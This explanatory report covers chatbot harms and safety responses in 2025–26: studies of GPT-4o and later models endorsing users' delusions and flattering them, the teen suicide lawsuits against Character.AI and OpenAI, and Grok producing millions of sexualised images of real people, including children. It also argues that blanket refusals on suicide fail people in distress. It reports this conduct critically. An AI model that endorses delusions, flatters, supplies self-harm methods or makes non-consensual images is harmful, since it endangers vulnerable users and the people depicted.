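*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the invented patient with the chat histories of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The study replayed 589 stretches of conversation and had each model write its own reply wherever the original chatbot had answered. GPT-4o's replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, at a rate of 50.3 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Sycophancy fell from 35.5 percent to about 21 percent.

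GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, had also scored about 21 percent for sycophancy and 32.3 percent for delusions. OpenAI's later work therefore brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before GPT-4o and reduced support for delusions well below its earlier level. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did the scoring, and in earlier checks this method had matched human judgments 78 percent of the time. The scores may therefore contain errors, but probably not enough to explain a threefold difference.

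Moore and colleagues found that longer histories made GPT-5.4 somewhat worse, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that they made GPT-5.2 safer. The two results may be compatible, because the studies made different comparisons. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, and a model with no history has few warning signs to detect. Moore and colleagues added older messages to conversations that already contained plenty of warning signs, so the additions may mainly have given the model more to imitate. This explanation is consistent with GPT-5.2's safety score, which rose over the first 50 turns and then levelled off.

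A model can also recognise a problem without handling it well. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages over 30 days, written as if by someone slowly becoming psychotic. GPT-5.1 Instant first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 7, and GPT-4o on day 22. Yet GPT-5.1 never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, while GPT-4o did once and three newer Claude models did on most days. We might expect this from a company that wants people to keep chatting, but one scripted conversation per model isn't enough to establish why OpenAI's model behaved this way.

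*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a related weakness in smaller open-source models. They could identify a user's distress when researchers asked them to, but often failed to act on it when the user was also delusional.

### What fits in a screenshot

When a screenshot shows ChatGPT praising a terrible idea, anyone can see the fault, other users can try the same prompt, and OpenAI can't easily blame the person who posted it. It is harder to show that the model reinforced a delusion. With no prior conversation, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but after 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". A screenshot of the later reply would leave out the conversation that led to it, and OpenAI could reasonably say that the user had steered the model there.

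That difference helps explain why OpenAI removed the April update within days but was slower to fix the broader problem. GPT-4o had been capable of feeding delusions since its release in May 2024, and the first large improvement in the tests came with GPT-5, 15 months later. There was little public pressure for most of that time because reports of delusions were rare until mid-2025. The hospital cases that clinicians recorded after GPT-4o's release became public even later.

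We might expect a company in this position to reduce the embarrassing compliments and neglect risky behaviour such as accepting delusions. Nicholls and colleagues found that praise for the user didn't consistently rise and fall with risky behaviour, so this would be possible. The original GPT-4o was only mildly flattering, yet it readily accepted Lee's delusions.

But OpenAI's models changed in the opposite way. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the app, reinforcement of delusions fell by 70 percent and sycophancy by 53 percent. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in the replayed conversations, they fell by 69 percent and about 41 percent. Sycophancy, which made the April update notorious, has improved less, perhaps because many users enjoy it.

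## What OpenAI and Character.AI changed after the teenage suicide lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But families who sued over teenagers' deaths described a fault that develops over months of private conversation, which restoring an older version wouldn't have fixed. In the two best-known cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, in October 2024, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both companies later changed their products, but most of the detailed measurements come from OpenAI.

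### Character.AI's first year of changes

Garcia's lawsuit blamed Character.AI's chatbots for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had had long, intimate conversations with them (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). She also sued Google and the company's two founders, whom Google had recently rehired in a $2.7 billion deal.

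| Date | Outside pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and national newspapers cover the case | Adds a pop-up that directs some users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Introduces a more restrictive model for under-18s |
| March 2025 | | Offers parents a weekly summary of a child's use |
| May 2025 | A judge refuses to dismiss Garcia's case | |
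| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry, and Garcia testifies to a Senate subcommittee | |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | | Agrees in principle to settle with the families |
| October 2026 | 40 attorneys general ask for child protections in any sale | Files for bankruptcy |

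The first three measures changed the product little. The pop-up appeared only when someone typed words the system recognised, and the weekly summary listed the characters a child had talked to but not what they had said to each other.

Later reports suggest that these measures didn't work well. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The reporter was an adult, so the stricter model for registered minors may not have applied to her, but it also may not apply to a child who gives a false age when signing up.

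Kentucky's attorney general has since sued over conversations in which Character.AI's chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the conversations took place in 2025 and that some allegedly involved children. If the allegations are accurate, the chatbots did this after the company had introduced its pop-up and its model for minors.

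Character.AI took down the Epstein chatbot and others that the Bureau had flagged. Reporters had previously found characters imitating dead teenagers, including Setzer. Users create the characters, so removing one after a news story doesn't stop somebody from making another and does little to protect other children.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced a much bigger change on 29 October 2025. It said that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In the meantime, it would limit their chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit as the deadline approached. The company also introduced an age-checking system and said teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

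This stopped the age group the families were most concerned about from using the feature they had complained about. But it did not ban minors completely. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office objected in its complaint that a new feature called Stories still let under-18s set up scenarios between chatbots, including explicit and romantic ones.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the change a "good first step". She also said the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy, and that it had kept the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. Child safety advocates praised the move but shared some of her doubts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

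A year later, Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour alleged in Kentucky's lawsuit and couldn't. That is mildly encouraging, but one reporter's test is weak evidence about a service with a huge number of user-made characters. It also doesn't show how many minors still get past the age check.

### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

Character.AI and the other defendants argued in court that the First Amendment bars attempts to regulate a chatbot's words through injury lawsuits. Judge Anne Conway let the case continue in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", the Daily Journal reported. She declined to decide the question in the company's favour at an early stage, but she did not rule that chatbots have no First Amendment protection.

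Higher courts never had to answer that question in Garcia's case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the court filings. Calvert (2026) wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the founders and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were also likely to settle. We can't infer from the settlement whether the chatbots caused the deaths, because companies settle both strong and weak cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

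Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company, which owed more than $50 million, attributed its failure to high development costs. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the dangers of the product don't fully explain the bankruptcy.

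The bankruptcy also puts the safety changes in doubt. Character.AI continues to operate while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property unless someone makes a better offer. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, and listed an auction on 1 December and a court hearing on the sale on 3 and 4 December.

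A new owner may not feel bound by promises that Character.AI made voluntarily. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The age limit could outlast the company if the court makes it a condition of the sale. Otherwise, a buyer could drop it wherever the law allows.

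### OpenAI's changes after the Raine lawsuit

In their complaint, the Raines alleged that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son, Adam, information about suicide methods and drew him further into despair when a person might have urged him to get help, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A court can examine the second allegation without deciding why Adam died, because it concerns how the company designed its product.

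| Date | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Lists safeguards it hopes to improve |
| 2 September | | Promises parental controls and the rerouting of sensitive chats |
| 11 September | The FTC sends questions to seven companies | |
| 16 September | Matthew Raine testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Says it will estimate users' ages |
| 29 September | | Releases parental controls |
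| 3 October | | Updates ChatGPT's default model |
| 27 October | | Publishes its measurements of the update |
| November | Seven more lawsuits | Denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death |
| January 2026 | | Starts to introduce age prediction |
| February | A California court joins 12 cases | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June to October | Nine states sue | |

*Parental controls* let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. *Age prediction* estimates whether someone is under 18 from their account information and how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter settings if they seem to be. *Rerouting* passes sensitive messages from one model to another that OpenAI considers safer. The October update changed how the default model itself responds.

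OpenAI acted much faster than Character.AI. It released parental controls 34 days after the lawsuit and the model update four days later, whereas Character.AI took a year to end open-ended chat for minors. But OpenAI didn't exclude teenagers from its main product, and its changes cost it less.

### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the update had led to 65 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards for suicide and self-harm, 65 percent fewer for psychosis and mania, and 80 percent fewer for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm.

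| What OpenAI tested | Compared with | Who judged the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | OpenAI, by its own estimate | 65% fewer replies that didn't fully comply |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Automated graders | Compliance rose from 77% to 91% |
| A sample of 630 from difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Clinicians working with OpenAI | 52% fewer undesired replies |
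| Difficult prompts showing intent to self-harm | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | A language model | Acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% |
| Difficult prompts asking for instructions | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | A language model | Acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0% |

All five results show improvement, which is reassuring, but the improvements differ more in size than they first appear to. A rise in compliance from 77 to 91 percent means failures fell from 23 to 9 percent, a reduction of 61 percent. On the last two tests, failures fell by 47 and 44 percent. The largest reduction, 65 percent, comes from real conversations, which outsiders can't examine.

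A reply that didn't "fully comply" with OpenAI's standards might have described a suicide method, or it might have been kind and sensible but left out a helpline. The published figures don't separate these failures, so the 65 percent could be mostly small omissions. The figures for the last two tests have the opposite weakness, because they count a reply as acceptable if it contains nothing that OpenAI prohibits. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score.

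The clinicians' result is the most independent of the five but the least useful for judging the response to the lawsuit. They compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, so some of the 52 percent improvement could have come with the original GPT-5, which OpenAI released nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. The result is also relative, so a fall from 40 undesired replies in 100 to 19 would look almost the same as a fall from 4 to 2.

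Clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, but OpenAI did not report what share of replies they considered undesirable, which readers would need to judge how far that agreement exceeds chance. If clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, two of them guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 71 percent would show some real agreement. If they considered one in five undesirable, random guesses in the same proportions would agree 68 percent of the time, so 71 percent would be barely better than chance.

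OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Reliability in long conversations is relevant to the Raine case because Adam Raine had used ChatGPT for months. But OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standard itself, and the models could still fail up to one time in 20.

### What outsiders found

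*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) provides the best independent baseline. It was published on the day the Raines sued. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk, according to how likely the answer was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

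None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk. But the chatbots didn't distinguish well between the intermediate levels of risk, so they could answer a question that clinicians considered high-risk as directly as a much safer one.

This test is a good baseline for measuring improvement in how chatbots answer single questions, because anybody can put the same 30 questions to a later model. But a chatbot could pass it and still respond badly to someone who had been confiding in it for months, which is the kind of conversation described in the lawsuits.

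For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and the original GPT-5. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI's clinicians, however, found the October version much better.

Both findings could be correct. The campaign group tested GPT-5 before the October update and through the API, where ChatGPT's extra safeguards don't apply. It also counted a reply as harmful if it contained dangerous information, even if it also gave a warning and a helpline, whereas a clinician might have judged the reply as a whole. If the August version was no better than GPT-4o on such prompts, OpenAI had more to repair that autumn than its comparison with GPT-4o suggests.

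Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI later that autumn. In November they reported that the chatbots had become better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide but still missed less obvious signs of distress, particularly in longer conversations. For example, a teenager might mention sleeping badly and, a few days later, giving away a guitar, without ever using a word that a filter recognises.

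The studies of delusions by Nicholls and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues support the view that OpenAI's models have kept improving since then. The users in these studies were losing touch with reality, and only some were suicidal, so the results don't transfer directly to suicide cases. But the studies used long conversations, and GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation history grew. This is the best outside evidence that OpenAI has made progress on the weakness that the Raines' case exposed.

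### Whether age limits and parental controls work

Parental controls apply only to a particular account. In October 2025 the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler got around ChatGPT's controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. A teenager also has to accept the link to a parent, and the children in most danger may be those whose parents don't know they confide in a chatbot.

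Alerts can fail even when the accounts are linked. Chakarian's 2026 report describes warnings that never reached families in the situation the controls were meant for. A parent who has switched on alerts may worry less, so a failed alert could be worse than having no alerts.

OpenAI's age prediction is meant to identify minors without relying on the age they claim, but its errors affect many people. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the system classifies 90 percent of both adults and minors correctly (invented figures). It would catch 90 minors and miss ten. It would also mistake 90 of the 900 adults for minors, so half of the people placed under teenage restrictions would be adults. Unless the system became more accurate, OpenAI could catch more of the ten missed minors only by restricting more adults.

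Character.AI faces the same problem with higher stakes, because a minor who passes for an adult gets access to the whole product. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also complained that some of its guardrails were easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Such guardrails may still protect teenagers who don't try hard to get around them. A fair test would measure how many minors get through, for example by recruiting teenagers, with their parents' consent, and checking how the services classify them.

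### The four questions, change by change

| Change | Did the behaviour change? | Who measured it? | Did it last? | Did the harm move elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Yes, for minors it identifies | Reporters' spot checks | Depends on the sale | Possibly to Stories or other apps |
| OpenAI's October 2025 update | Yes | Mainly OpenAI | Later models did better still | GPT-4o stayed available to developers |
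| OpenAI's rerouting | Probably | Outsiders, indirectly | Matters less since GPT-4o left ChatGPT | Doesn't protect users of other companies' apps |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Only on linked accounts | Reporters, who found gaps | Unclear | Easily, to a second account |
| OpenAI's age prediction | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI | Too recent to judge | Possibly to services without it |

The indirect evidence for rerouting is the gap that Kirgis and colleagues found between GPT-4o in the app and GPT-4o through the API. That gap may have other causes.

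By these standards, the October update is the most convincing fix and parental controls are the least convincing. The update reached everyone who used the default model, and parents and teenagers didn't have to do anything to get it. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT may have done as much good, because plaintiffs' lawyers focus on that model's design. But OpenAI presented the removal as a response to low demand, not as a safety measure.

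The hardest question to answer is whether the harm moved elsewhere. In a Common Sense Media survey published in July 2025, 72 percent of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and over half used one regularly. That demand didn't disappear when Character.AI closed its open-ended chats. Some of those teenagers probably now see more of their friends, and others will have moved to a smaller app that has fewer safeguards and that no reporters are watching. Nobody can tell from Character.AI's figures how many did each, because the company can't track users who leave.

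### Lawsuits, regulators or work already planned

The order of events at Character.AI suggests that regulators and legislators had more influence than reporters. The company made only modest changes during a year of damaging coverage. It announced the new age limit about seven weeks after the FTC began its inquiry, 16 days after California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law, and one day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI said questions from regulators were part of the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to pressure from lawmakers and to the lawsuits.

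Neither the FTC's inquiry nor California's law fully explains why Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. The FTC questioned seven companies, and Character.AI said it was going further than its peers. California's law requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, remind minors to take breaks and eventually report to the state, but it doesn't require such a ban. It also lets injured users sue, which made serving teenagers a greater legal risk for a small company that already faced several lawsuits.

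News coverage probably influenced the companies largely through these other pressures. Senators invited Garcia and Raine to testify because their cases were well known, and a legislator who has heard a parent describe a child's death finds it harder to let the industry regulate itself. So publicity can be an important cause of a change even when the company is responding directly to a regulator.

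At Meta, news coverage led to changes more directly. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that the company's guidelines let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and it had removed them, and it later announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters. But the FTC was also questioning Meta by then, so the changes can't be credited to the coverage alone.

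OpenAI had planned some of its changes before the Raines sued. In its October account of the update, OpenAI recalled saying when it released GPT-5 in early August 2025 that it was already developing better tests and safeguards for emotional distress. On the day of the lawsuit, it published a list of intended improvements that it couldn't have worked out in a few hours, though it may have known that the lawsuit was coming.

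According to the MIT Media Lab article, OpenAI's idea of nudging people to take breaks made no progress until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected. The lawsuit may likewise have made it harder for a product team to postpone other safeguards. This is most likely for parental controls, because OpenAI promised them within a week of the lawsuit and released them within five weeks. Internal records of when staff proposed each safeguard and when managers approved it would show how much the lawsuit mattered.

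### The price of caution

A company that fears lawsuits has reason to make its chatbot say as little as possible about suicide. In McBain and colleagues' test, Gemini was much less likely than ChatGPT to answer directly, and sometimes didn't give even basic statistics. That protects Google from blame for a bad answer, but it doesn't help a worried father who wants to know the warning signs or a student writing an essay.

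The harm is greater for someone in distress. A person who has finally told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and gets only a phone number in reply, may conclude that nobody wants to hear about them. Some won't call, because they fear the police or have had a bad experience with a helpline. It would be better for the chatbot to give the number, keep the conversation going, and encourage the person to contact someone they trust. OpenAI says it trains its models to respond with care as well as to refer people to help. Its published scores don't show whether people who received such replies felt able to keep talking, or contacted anyone.

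Character.AI's age limit had a downside for teenagers who had come to depend on a character. They had less than four weeks' notice. Jain warned that cutting them off suddenly could affect them psychologically, and adults' protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o suggest that she was right to worry. Reducing the daily limit in stages was a sensible precaution, but it would have been more useful for the company to ask those teenagers how they were a month later.

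Age checks also reduce privacy for everyone, including adults. A service can ask for an identity document or a photograph of the user's face, or study a user's behaviour to guess their age. Each method gives the service more personal information, so someone who wants to ask about abuse or sexuality may decide not to. Parental alerts may also discourage a teenager from talking about distress that involves their parents.

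Character.AI's users confided in characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The 40 attorneys general pointed out that the company had collected sensitive data through these chats. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy and trying to sell substantially all of its assets. A teenager who told a pretend therapist about self-harm in 2024 couldn't have known that a new owner might acquire that conversation two years later.

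The companies may still have been right to act despite these drawbacks. But judging their changes requires evidence on both whether bad replies fell and whether people who needed to talk still could. Neither company has published much about the second question.

### The cases still before the courts

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, it pointed to his earlier risk factors and the many times ChatGPT referred him to help, and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. This last argument is weaker than the other two because OpenAI had no reliable way of checking ages at the time. It has since built one because it knows that teenagers ignore such terms.

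The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge combined 12 California lawsuits into a single proceeding and paused them until the court assigned a judge to oversee it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, but it was opposed by the Raines, who had the oldest case and the most to lose from a delay. By August the new judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

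Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations filed in eight courts than to eight separate investigations, even though they add eight to the number of lawsuits.

Private plaintiffs filed four more suits that day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. This is only the plaintiffs' account, but few of the tests above would detect the danger it describes, because a conversation about ancient philosophy needn't contain any of the usual warning signs.

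KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in December. Their lawyers expect to examine terabytes of OpenAI's data and question its employees. That could reveal when OpenAI learned of the risks and how its safeguards performed in real conversations, which outsiders currently can't check. If OpenAI settles first, as Character.AI did, most of that evidence may stay private.

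## Grok's sexualised images: restrictions announced under pressure

Outsiders could learn little about how ChatGPT handled suicidal users because the conversations were private. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns. When users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images in December 2025 and January 2026, the results appeared publicly on X, so researchers and reporters could count the images and test each restriction soon after X announced it.

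The public account also made the abuse easier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that someone who wanted to humiliate a person this way used to need a specialised tool, a photograph and somewhere to post the result. On X, a single reply to the person's own post could be enough.

### How many images, and of what

The image-editing feature launched on 29 December, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They date the surge to Musk's posts, but the feature was only two days old then and might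 have spread quickly without him.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that had tested GPT-5, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images analysed | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexual images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
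| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total on X | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days |

CCDH and the Times both used AI to classify the images, and the Times's reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH is a long-standing critic of X, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech there (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January). But CCDH's hostility can't explain the scale, because the Times's lower figure was still in the millions.

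CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 on X. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

The 3 million figure is also less precise than it looks, because CCDH counted anyone shown in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had agreed. Musk's bikini picture would count under these criteria. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* nevertheless described the estimate as a count of "nonconsensual sexual images of real people". Nobody has counted those for January. Even if they made up only a tenth of CCDH's total, there would have been 300,000 in 11 days.

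### A warning, a paywall and a block

X first blamed its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that, at the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. According to Techdirt, police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. But the warning did not change Grok itself, so it protected the people in the photographs only if it deterred users.

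Late on 8 January, X began limiting Grok's image creation to paying subscribers. The company said this would stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to the German broadcaster DW. Users who have given X a credit card number may well be more careful. Conger and colleagues found that the limit significantly reduced the number of images.

The paywall also blocked much less than the first reports suggested. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, and other reporters quoted a message from Grok's account that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, found that free editing was still available and criticised outlets for treating a chatbot as a company spokesperson. TechSpot noted that people who didn't pay could also still make images in the separate Grok app, although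 the app didn't publish them.

On 14 January, X announced that it would block everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It would also stop users from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block wasn't working yet.

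A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website still let people make sexual images in private. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) would have given readers a different impression. Reports that a company has fixed a problem can be as inaccurate as reports of the harm, and the error favours the company.

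### What Grok still produced in February and March

The best test of the restrictions is a study by Fontana and colleagues, which began five weeks after the block. X had refused them access to its data in late 2025, so they used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times. From 19 February to 27 March they collected 2 million conversations, including about 50,000 with Grok-made images that were still available.

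A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher checked each by hand. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent of the full set, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Excluding the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

The abuse on X probably fell a great deal after the restrictions, but it didn't stop. CCDH had found it in 65 percent of Grok's images, while Fontana and colleagues found it in 3 percent of image conversations, using a narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues decline to say whether the abuse fell, because they have no data from before the restrictions. But the gap is so large that different definitions probably don't account for all of it, and reporters had seen Grok refusing requests it used to accept. Cases still appeared throughout the five weeks,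 and on one day they exceeded 6 percent of image conversations.

The study also casts doubt on the argument for the paywall. All 1,526 cases came from only 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. If the limit was working as X had announced, these users were paying customers whom X could identify. X could have prevented many of the cases by suspending a few accounts early.

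Most of the requests were for changes to someone's clothes or pose, often in several small steps. A filter for explicit words will miss many of these, since a request to change an outfit can be innocent. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation and comparing the original photograph with the result before Grok posts it. This takes more work than blocking a list of words, and it would sometimes stop harmless edits.

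About 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The researchers classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because their model identified people's public roles correctly only 52 percent of the time.

### An apology in July 2025, but not in January

xAI had handled an earlier scandal quite differently. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", according to an NPR story that Fontana and colleagues cite. Within days, xAI apologised and gave a technical explanation. It said that an update, live for about 16 hours, had made Grok prone to echo extremist posts by users. The company removed the faulty code and published Grok's new system prompt. Outsiders couldn't verify the whole explanation, but they could at least read the prompt.

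X's January statements, as the press quoted them, contained no apology and didn't explain why Grok had accepted the requests. "We remain committed to making X a safe platform for everyone," the company wrote, and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. X's record made that commitment hard to believe. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks, though it quickly removed images they reported for copyright infringement.

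One reason for the difference may be that xAI lost nothing by removing the faulty code in July, whereas the image editor was popular. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. It was also easier to blame users in January, because they had asked for the images that Grok produced.

### Why X went further

When X introduced the paywall, newspapers had been covering the images for about a week and regulators were already involved. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general then began one too, and several countries had blocked Grok or started inquiries before X announced the wider block, according to a news story on LexisNexis. Because so much happened within ten days, we can't tell which of these most influenced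 X's decisions.

The design of the block suggests that the law mattered a lot to X. It stopped people from generating images of real people in underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company worried mainly about the people in the pictures would have had no reason to limit the block this way, since someone in any country can alter a woman's photograph.

The block also covered roughly what regulators had the power to act on. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't generally cover what a chatbot produces in private. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, similarly covers Grok on X but not separate nudification apps. The Grok app may have been left alone for that reason, because its images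 were private and caused less embarrassment, or for both reasons.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. X depends on advertising and subscriptions, so losing its payment providers could be worse than the fine. Ofcom stressed that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site, so X was probably responding to a small chance of a very large loss.

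It hasn't suffered that loss in Britain, where Ofcom's investigation was still open in October 2026 and had made no finding against X. But the investigation had already led X to fix a different fault, which had little to do with the news reports about Grok. Ofcom discovered that some accounts could view pornography on X without proving that they belonged to adults. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation for the time being. So a regulator that can inspect a company's systems can find faults that haven't caused a scandal. It may still need a scandal to start looking, since Ofcom opened the case after "widespread reports" about Grok.

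### From Grok to the EU ban

Apps that undress people in photographs had caused scandals in Europe for years without leading to a ban. Köver (2026) argues in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of these apps. In mid-January, members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

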